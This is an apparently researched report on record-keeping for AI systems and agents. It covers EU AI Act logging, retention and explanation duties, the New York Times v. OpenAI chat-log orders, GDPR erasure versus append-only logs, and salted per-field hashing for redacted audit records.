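Several of the drafts cite the 2024 EU AI Act, but it requires less than some of them claim. Suppliers of high-risk AI systems must build in automatic logging, and whoever controls the logs must keep them for at least six months. The logging articles do not mention signatures, hashes, linked records or reasons, and they will not apply before December 2027.

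### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its purpose. Annex I of the Act covers safety components of products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections.

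Essential services include credit. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals are high-risk unless their purpose is to detect fraud. TIBET's credit model is therefore high-risk if the borrower is a person rather than a company. Flight booking is not on the high-risk list, so the logging duties would not apply to any of the three agents in the flight dispute.

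A supplier can argue that a system in one of the eight areas poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment before selling the system. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so suppliers can't use it for credit models.

A group of agents that share a task is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, extend to connected agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. For example, a lender might use one agent to collect an applicant's documents, another to calculate a score and a third to write to the applicant. On this reading, the lender could not avoid the logging duties by calling each agent a separate, harmless tool. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft covers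 only classification. The Commission had not yet published guidance on how to comply.

### What Article 12 requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* page contains the official text on record-keeping. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may become a risk or undergo a substantial modification
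- helping the supplier to monitor the system after selling it
- helping the organisation that uses the system to monitor how it operates

All three are about supervising a system, and none is about settling a dispute over a single decision. Only remote biometric identification systems, such as police software that compares faces on camera with a watchlist, have a list of compulsory contents:

| Compulsory item | Example |
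|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | 3 May, 14:00 to 16:00 |
| Reference database | A list of missing persons |
| Input that led to a match | The camera image |
| People who verified the result | The two officers who checked it |

There is no such list for a credit model. A supplier might argue that this entry is enough:

```
{"time":"2028-01-24T10:30:05Z","model":"credit-scoring-v2.3.1",
 "event":"decision","output":"APPROVED"}
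```

A regulator could reply that monitoring a model for unfair refusals requires the applicants' data, or at least a reference to it. That is a strong argument, but it depends on the meaning of "relevant", which Article 12 does not define.

Article 12 also governs only the system's ability to record, and does not require a lender to keep logging switched on. The lender has that duty indirectly, because it must follow the supplier's instructions for use, so those instructions should cover logging.

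### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

The Act requires both the supplier of the system (the "provider") and the organisation that uses it (the "deployer") to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly those on data protection, can change that period. activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, a copy of the legal text, contains the duty on providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* contains the duty on deployers.

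The company that runs the credit model, whether the supplier on its own servers or the bank, probably controls the detailed logs. If a cloud company stores the logs for both, the supplier and the bank might each claim that the other controls them, so their contract should settle the question.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a loan decision. An applicant who discovers after a year that the bank used the wrong income figure may find that the supplier has already deleted its log. The applicant could argue that decisions with effects that last for years call for a longer period, but the Act gives no figure beyond the minimum. Banks must instead keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires. That rule does not cover a bank's software supplier unless the supplier is itself a financial institution.

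### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, the date that several drafts give. The EU's legislators postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, explaining that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

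| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Logging and retention, Annex III systems such as credit models | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging and retention, Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that are already on the market | 2 August 2030 |

An exemption for older systems could matter more than the delay. If a supplier puts a credit model on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the supplier can keep selling new copies under the exemption. A minor update from version 2.3.1 to 2.3.2 probably wouldn't count as significant, but replacing the scoring model with a language model probably would.

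The sample loan decision in version 00 of TIBET is dated 24 January 2026, so the bank was already using the model by then. Under the exemption, a private bank could run that model for years with no duty under the Act to log its decisions. The sample record nevertheless lists the AI Act among the rules that govern the decision. An auditor should check such a label against the law in force on the record's date.

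### Applying the articles to the loan

Now suppose that the bank buys a new credit model in 2028, so that all the high-risk duties apply:

| Company | What it must do | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Build in automatic logging, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Which events and fields serve the three purposes |
| Bank | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls with its financial documents, and tell the applicant that it uses a high-risk system | Whether to record the lending policy, the threshold, the reason and any human review |

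Neither company has to link the approval to the loan application, sign the record or give an outsider a copy. The bank would not break any of these articles by keeping TIBET's record with the wrong parent, which leads back to a question about account permissions.

These articles give the applicant no right to see the log, but regulators have broader powers. Deployers must cooperate with the authorities, and the omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office extra powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can order the company to explain such a system and to retain any data the Office needs to check compliance. Such an order could preserve logs for longer than six months if the Office acts before the company deletes them.

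### The right to an explanation

An applicant may be able to ask for an explanation instead. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out the conditions:

1. The bank made the decision on the basis of output from an Annex III system. (Systems for critical infrastructure are an exception.)
2. The decision has legal effects, or affects the applicant to a similar degree.
3. The applicant considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
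4. No other EU law already provides the same right.

The bank must then explain clearly what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The borrower in TIBET's example received the loan, so they would have little reason to claim harm. A rejected applicant who suspected discrimination would have a better case.

The research programme AlgoSoc published a commentary arguing that Article 86 may have little practical effect, because the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, contains an equivalent right. The GDPR right applies to decisions made by software alone. TIBET's loan had no human review, so an applicant in that position would probably rely on the GDPR. Article 86 adds more when an employee makes the final decision after seeing the model's score.

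The consumer organisation BEUC wants the explanations to be good enough for people to challenge a decision (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). A bank that saved only the word "refused" would struggle to provide such an explanation. Article 86 does not require the bank to record its reason, but a sensible bank would save the policy, the threshold and the main factors when it makes the decision.

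It is unclear when this right takes effect. The legislators postponed parts of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gives that date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed part. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says the classification rules for Annex III systems apply from December 2027. A bank that receives a request today could therefore reply that its credit model is not yet legally high-risk. The exemption for older systems might also defeat the request, since it covers almost the whole Act, not just the logging duties.

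### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 already applies, and it covers many systems that are not high-risk. Its scope includes AI that interacts directly with people, synthetic content, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes, and some text on matters of public interest (Reed Smith, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*).

If the booking agency's agent telephones a human clerk at the airline, the clerk must be told that the caller is an AI, unless this is obvious. If the agent contacts the airline's AI agent instead, this duty does not apply, because no person is interacting with an AI. The article does not require anyone to log the disclosure. An agency that expects a dispute should log it anyway, because it would otherwise be hard to prove what the clerk heard.

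### Checking the drafts' legal claims

The VAP draft, which proposed balancing attempts against outcomes, contains the most detailed account of Article 12. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, lists five requirements and a date:

| Claim about Article 12 | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Automatic recording over the system's lifetime | Correct |
| Traceability for risks, monitoring after sale and oversight of operation | Correct |
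| Retention for at least six months | Correct, but the duty is in Articles 19 and 26 |
| Tamper-evident storage | Not in Article 12, 19 or 26 |
| Records of manual overrides that identify the person | No general duty; biometric identification systems must record who verified the results |
| Enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Now 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The draft expires on 22 January 2027, so it must have come out around 21 July 2026, a few days before the Official Journal published the change that made its date wrong.

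The claim about tamper-evident storage is harder to defend. A lawyer might try to base it on Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. This would be a reason to protect the logs from hackers, but it would not stop the bank from editing them. Protection against tampering was one of the eleven categories that Birkholz, Heldt and Steele drew from legal and industry frameworks. A company that needs tamper protection to satisfy a regulator will have to look beyond the Act's logging articles.

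TIBET's version 00 has a similar problem. It calls the reason field "REQUIRED for regulatory compliance" without naming a provision. Its references include the AI Act, the GDPR and a Californian law on AI transparency. The AI Act does not require a reason in any log, and a bank can write an Article 86 explanation after it receives a request. Filling in the field may not satisfy Article 86 either. The sample reason is "Credit approved per policy 4.2", which leaves out what the AI system did and which facts about the applicant mattered.

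Because of these mistakes, a bank might pay for signed records because it believes the Act demands them, when an ordinary database could meet Article 12. Or it might adopt TIBET and assume it has complied, even though the supplier's logs omit events that matter for monitoring. There are good reasons to sign and link records, but they come from disputes in which the records may be needed as evidence, not from the Act.

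### The standards that should fill in the details

The main technical standard in preparation is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. ISO/IEC (2025) put a draft to a vote that ended in February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached the final-draft stage by June. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, had reached the earlier enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote, so neither standard was final.

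The *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards body, dates the international standard to 2026 but still labels the European edition a final draft. A catalogue entry for that edition gives a publication date of 14 June 2027. If the committee keeps to that date, suppliers of credit models will have less than six months to apply the standard before the logging duties begin.

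Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European standard fits that content to the articles of the Act. Companies can choose whether to follow the standards, but they have an incentive to do so. Once the Official Journal cites a European standard, regulators presume that a system built to it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

The 2025 draft is much more specific than Article 12 about when to make a log entry. Its triggers include:

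- software errors and unusual inputs
- user requests and, separately, their outcomes
- suspected attacks
- unwanted bias
- model drift, a change in the model's performance over time
- human intervention

The trigger for human intervention matches Kamimura's claim about manual overrides more closely than anything in Article 12 does. The separate triggers for requests and outcomes could also help an auditor apply the VAP draft's balancing test. Further clauses cover required and recommended information, storage, and third-party access.

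ISO/IEC concedes in the introduction that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. This is a fair defence of the Act's open wording, since a fixed list of fields might suit credit models but be useless for medical devices. It also means that gaps in a bank's logs may come to light when the first applicants dispute a decision.

The draft's overview calls for secure storage and access controls. Neither the overview nor the clause headings mention signatures, hash chains or independent logs. The detailed storage rules might require them, and the committee may have changed the text since 2025. A buyer should therefore check the final version. Nothing in Smith's account suggests that the European companion goes further.

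The draft contains little about chains that cross companies. It defines a log as a store of information about an AI system's events, and its overview describes traceability across the components of a system. A logging component may forward information to other systems, but judging by its headings, the draft does not seem to include a shared identifier that would follow a request from the agency to the airline.

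The Act comes closest to such a chain in Article 25(4), which the legislators reworded in the omnibus. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. If the bank's credit system relied on another company's language model, the agreement could require both companies to log the same identifier for each application. The article would not help the traveller, because flight booking is not high-risk and the agency's agent may have no contract with the user's agent.

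## ChatGPT logs in court: the privacy cost of complete records

A company that keeps more records than the AI Act requires will have better evidence in a dispute, but other people can demand that evidence too. The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI shows how broad those demands can be. The Times sued in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Other publishers brought similar cases, and one court now handles them together. The best evidence of what ChatGPT reproduced is in billions of conversations with people who have no part in the case.

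### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve its chat logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who supervises the exchange of evidence, refused a blanket order. She asked instead whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats users had told it to delete. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, and by May it had not said whether it would keep those chats without an order.

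In an *Order* of 13 May, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. From that day, deleting a conversation in ChatGPT no longer guaranteed that it would be erased.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI was also no longer required to hold conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) lists two exceptions: chats already saved under the order would remain accessible, and OpenAI had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged.

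### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read a sample of the logs. They first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The two sides then disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample or only the relevant part.

In a brief to the district judge, Sidney Stein, OpenAI (2025) proposed to search the sample for text that matched the publishers' works, hand over the matches, and describe the remaining conversations with statistics. It cited the publishers' estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would match, or 200 to 1,200 in the sample of 20 million. In a letter to Wang, the News Plaintiffs (2025) denied conceding that the rest were irrelevant. They cited OpenAI research suggesting that 14–24% of users look for information about people, current events, products and recipes,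 much of which newspapers also publish.

OpenAI argued that its software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers but was not designed to remove private facts, such as a medical condition or a trading strategy. Such facts can identify someone even without a name. In 2006, AOL released the search queries of 650,000 anonymised users, and reporters at the Times identified one of them. OpenAI also complained that the court had let the Times withhold its own staff's chat logs. The publishers answered that removing identifying details and limiting who could see the logs by court order gave users enough protection.

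In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. By OpenAI's account of her later ruling, she found conversations containing copied articles relevant to the publishers' claims and the rest relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, he accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but thought three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the limits on access. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein found that case different because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

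OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, or over a thousand per conversation. Wang called the redacted sample "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text.

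The dispute then turned to whether OpenAI had obeyed the orders. In a July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had kept deleting chats while the preservation order was in force, and had replaced over a million conversations chosen for the sample as a result. They also alleged that OpenAI had long had search tools that it told the court it lacked. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the motion mischaracterised events and complained about routine practices. No ruling on sanctions seems to have followed. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the parties were also still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide the copyright claims without a trial.

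### What this means for an evidence trail

Suppose the booking agency in the flight dispute keeps every exchange to answer refund claims. An airline that later sues the agency over unpaid commission might obtain the same records, including messages from travellers who said they were flying to a funeral or a clinic. The agency may have promised to delete those messages after a year, but a court can order it to keep them, and no record format can prevent such an order.

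The surest way to protect users' privacy is not to have their data. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that, for chatbots in general, keeping data no longer than necessary is a large part of collecting less of it. But the traveller with the wrong ticket needs the message that contained the word "cheap". If the agency deletes it after a week to protect the traveller's privacy, the evidence for a refund is lost too.

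Better-organised records could reduce how much a company has to disclose. OpenAI explained that it compresses old conversations, which leaves only limited metadata, such as the creation date, searchable. If each log had included a separate list of the web pages ChatGPT retrieved, the parties could have picked out the conversations that used Times articles without reading the others. Such a list would still reveal something about each user's interests, and it would not identify articles that the model reproduced from its training.

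### Erasure against append-only storage

The GDPR makes it harder still to keep everything. An organisation may hold only the personal data it needs, only for as long as it needs them, and must often erase them on request. Exceptions cover legal duties, such as the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs, and data needed in legal claims. A bank can therefore refuse to erase its record of a loan decision that a customer might still challenge, but would find it much harder to justify keeping every customer conversation forever in case someone sues.

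An American court order doesn't settle what European law allows. Dane Stuckey of OpenAI published an answer for users about whether the order to produce chats violated the GDPR. He wrote that OpenAI was complying because it had to follow the law, and that it was challenging the demand, but he did not say yes or no.

Append-only storage conflicts with erasure. In draft guidelines from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advises as a general rule against storing personal data in a blockchain if this conflicts with data-protection principles. It does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse, and warns that a design with no provision for erasure might force the operators to delete the whole chain. The same reasoning applies to any register whose operator cannot remove a name, including a transparency log that is not a blockchain.

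The board generally still treats a hash of personal data, such as a name, as personal data, because anyone who has or can guess the original can compute its hash and find the match. It prefers designs that keep the data outside the chain and combine them with a secret value before hashing. If the organisation later deletes both the data and the secret, the remaining hash should no longer identify anyone.

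The answer may also depend on who holds the hash. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the identities removed are not always personal data for every recipient. It depends on whether the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the person. A bank that keeps a customer's file alongside the hash clearly has such means, but the operator of an independent log that received only the hash may not, if the hashed input is hard to guess.

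### Why a hash of "yes" hides nothing

Suppose a bank registers the hash of a single field, which states whether an applicant has ever missed a payment. The field can be only `true` or `false`, so a curious reader has two hashes to compute:

| Value | Start of its SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| `true` | b5bea41b |
| `false` | fcbcf165 |

These hashes are the same for every applicant and every bank, so a reader who finds b5bea41b in the log knows that this applicant has missed a payment. The same attack works on any field with few likely values. A century has about 36,500 possible dates of birth, and a laptop can hash them all in a fraction of a second.

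The remedy is a salt, a random value that the bank adds to the field before hashing it. With a salt of 128 random bits, a reader who doesn't know the salt would have to try up to $2^{128}$ combinations, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, to test even a yes-or-no answer. Each field needs its own salt, because if the bank used one salt throughout, anyone who learned it from a disclosed field could guess the rest.

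The bank has to store the salt with the content, outside the log. When the applicant has a right to erasure, the bank deletes both. If it loses the salt by accident, it can no longer prove that the content matches the hash it registered, so it should protect the salt as carefully as the content.

### Three ways to delete without breaking the chain

Kühlewind and Birkholz want any future record format to let operators register only a hash. An operator that does this can delete a conversation while the log and all its proofs stay intact. This method works only if one party or a few known parties hold the content. If the agency sent copies to the airline and a cloud provider, it has to get those deleted too.

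The agency encrypts each traveller's messages with a separate key and deletes the key on request. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, wherever it is stored, including in backups. But one forgotten copy of the key would make them all readable again. Encrypted messages should also stay out of a permanent public log, because someone may break today's encryption decades from now, and nobody could then withdraw the messages.

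The third method removes the record and leaves a marker in its place. When an operator deletes a record containing personal data, van de Meent and AI recommend keeping a "tombstone" with the record's identifier, its hash, the time of deletion and the reason. This lets an honest bank explain a gap, but there are three problems with the design:

- The hash has no salt. An employee who knows everything in the deleted record except whether the bank approved the loan can compute both versions and see which one matches.
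- Their rules for checking a chain do not mention tombstones. A program that follows them would report a missing parent even after a lawful deletion.
- The recommended contents include neither a signature nor the name of whoever ordered the deletion. A bank could remove an embarrassing approval and give "retention policy" as the reason.

A better marker would carry the signature of the person who authorised the deletion and a reference to the customer's request or the retention rule. If the bank registered the marker with an independent log at the time of deletion, it could not invent one after an investigation began. An auditor could also check whether deletions cluster around complaints.

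### TIBET's redacted copies

Often the bank only wants to show an auditor part of a record, so nobody needs to delete anything. Van de Meent and AI let the bank do this by replacing a sensitive part with its hash. They write that "the token hash is still verifiable" afterwards and that the signature remains valid. The signature does, but the auditor can't connect it to the text they are shown.

The reason is that TIBET computes one hash over the whole record. Suppose the bank refuses a loan and signs this record, shown with an invented hash:

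```
decision: REFUSED
reason:   Applicant lives in a high-risk postcode
hash:     8c2e      signature over 8c2e: valid
```

It then sends the auditor a redacted copy in which it has also rewritten the reason:

```
decision: redacted:sha256:41d7
reason:   Score 0.60 is below threshold 0.75
hash:     8c2e      signature over 8c2e: valid
```

The auditor can check that the bank's key signed 8c2e, but checking that the visible reason belongs to 8c2e requires hashing the original record, including the hidden decision. Even an honest redacted copy would produce a different hash, so the auditor can't use a mismatch to determine whether the reason is genuine. The bank could even attach the hash and signature from another customer's record.

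Honest banks have a problem too, because a program that followed TIBET's rule on invalid hashes would reject every redacted copy.

The hashes that replace the hidden parts have no salt either. In TIBET's example of a credit approval, the hidden ERIN part would contain a decision, an amount, a confidence and three scores. If the decision has two possible values, the amount is a multiple of 1,000 up to 100,000, and the confidence has two decimal places, the number of combinations without the scores is

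$$2 \times 100 \times 101 = 20{,}200.$$

The three scores, with 101 possible values each, raise the number of possible combinations to about 21 billion. A single graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes a second, so an auditor who knew the layout could recover the redacted part in well under a minute by trying them all.

### Signing each field separately

A format can fix both faults by hashing every field with its own salt and signing the list of hashes. For a field with salt $s_i$, name $n_i$ and value $v_i$,

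$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(s_i, n_i, v_i),$$

and the bank signs $h_1, h_2, \ldots, h_k$ together. For the refused loan, again with invented values:

| Field | Salt | Value | Field hash | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decision | 7f19 | REFUSED | a3d0 | Hash only |
| reason | c250 | Applicant lives in a high-risk postcode | 5e8b | Salt, name and value |
| applicant | 08ea | J. Smith | 91f4 | Hash only |

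The auditor proceeds like this:

1. Check the bank's signature on the list a3d0, 5e8b, 91f4.
2. Hash the salt c250, the name "reason" and the text supplied.
3. Confirm that the result, 5e8b, is on the signed list.

If the bank rewrites the reason, step 2 gives a hash that isn't on the list. The auditor still can't guess the decision from a3d0, because the bank has kept the salt 7f19 secret.

Digital credentials already work this way. SD-JWT, an IETF format for credentials with selective disclosure, lets someone prove that they are over 18 without showing the name and address on the same credential. The issuer can also add decoy hashes to hide how many fields the credential has.

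TIBET could adopt the method by computing each record's hash from its field hashes, although programs written for version 02 would then reject the new records. It would also need smaller fields, because ERACHTER holds the reason as a single piece of text, and a bank could reveal only all of it or none. In the ChatGPT logs, OpenAI redacted individual words and phrases within messages, and a scheme that signs whole messages could not have confirmed that the remaining words were original. The software would have had to split each message into short pieces and sign a salted hash of each before anyone knew what would need hiding. That multiplies the storage, since every piece needs a 16-byte salt and a 32-byte hash.

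Field hashes also let the bank choose what to show. It might disclose a harmless reason and withhold the field that records an employee's override. A regulator should specify in advance which fields an auditor always receives, or require the field names to stay visible so the auditor knows what to ask for.

### What remains visible without the content

Now suppose that the companies in the flight case hide every message, and an outsider can see only the identifiers and times:

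| Time | Trace | Record | Parent | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | T77 | 1 | none | user-123 |
| 10:01 | T77 | 2 | 1 | Travel agency |
| 10:02 | T77 | 3 | 2 | Airline |
| 10:04 | T77 | 4 | 1 | Fertility clinic |

The table suggests that user-123 is travelling for fertility treatment, even though none of the conversation has been disclosed. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe three leaks of this kind. The shared trace identifier shows roughly how large the task is, the list of earlier parties shows who took part, and the parent links show how the work branched. They note that people already use data from ordinary tracing systems to profile accounts and plan attacks.

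Registration also reveals that an interaction took place and roughly when, even if the log holds only a hash, because the receipt ties the record to a position in the log. The log's operator might notice that a hospital's agent registers far more records than usual one night and infer an emergency.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several countermeasures, each of which makes an audit harder:

| Countermeasure | What it hides | What it costs the auditor |
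|---|---|---|
| Register a hash and keep the content elsewhere | Conversations, from readers of the log | The holder of the content has to keep it and hand it over |
| Refer to a tool's output by its hash, or encrypt it for one auditor | The data that the agent retrieved | Another auditor needs the original data or the key |
| Encrypt the trace identifier for chosen auditors | The link between companies' records | An auditor whom nobody chose in advance cannot join the records |
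| Use a different identifier with each service | The user's activity across services | Someone has to supply the table that matches the identifiers |
| Replace the list of earlier parties with a code when a request leaves a company | Who took part earlier | Only the company that issued the code can explain it |

Encrypting the trace identifier prevents linking only if the encrypted version is different each time. If the airline and the clinic both receive the same encrypted version of T77, they can use it to link their records just as they could with T77 itself. It is also hard to choose in advance which auditors can decrypt the identifier. A company could encrypt it for its regulator today, but a court might appoint a different expert two years later, who would need the regulator's help.

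With separate identifiers, the airline might know the task as Q31 and the clinic as M08. The user's app would hold the table linking both to T77. This protects the user well, because neither company can discover the other's involvement by comparing records. An auditor investigating the ticket would need only the airline's row and could leave the clinic out.

In the flight case, the agency could send the airline a code in place of "user-123, user-agent, agency-agent". But if it also passes on T77 and the parent record's identifier, the airline can still match its records with those of any other company that received T77. To prevent this, the agency would also have to use separate trace identifiers and replace the parent identifier.

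The last two methods also leave essential evidence with someone who may be at fault. If the agency holds the only explanation of a code, it can delete that explanation once the traveller complains. The agency could register a salted hash of each entry when it issues the code, which would stop it from substituting a false explanation later but not from deleting the true one. To guard against deletion, it would have to leave an encrypted copy with an independent party, such as an ombudsman, who would open it only in a dispute. The traveller would then have to trust the ombudsman to keep the copy safe and delete it on time.
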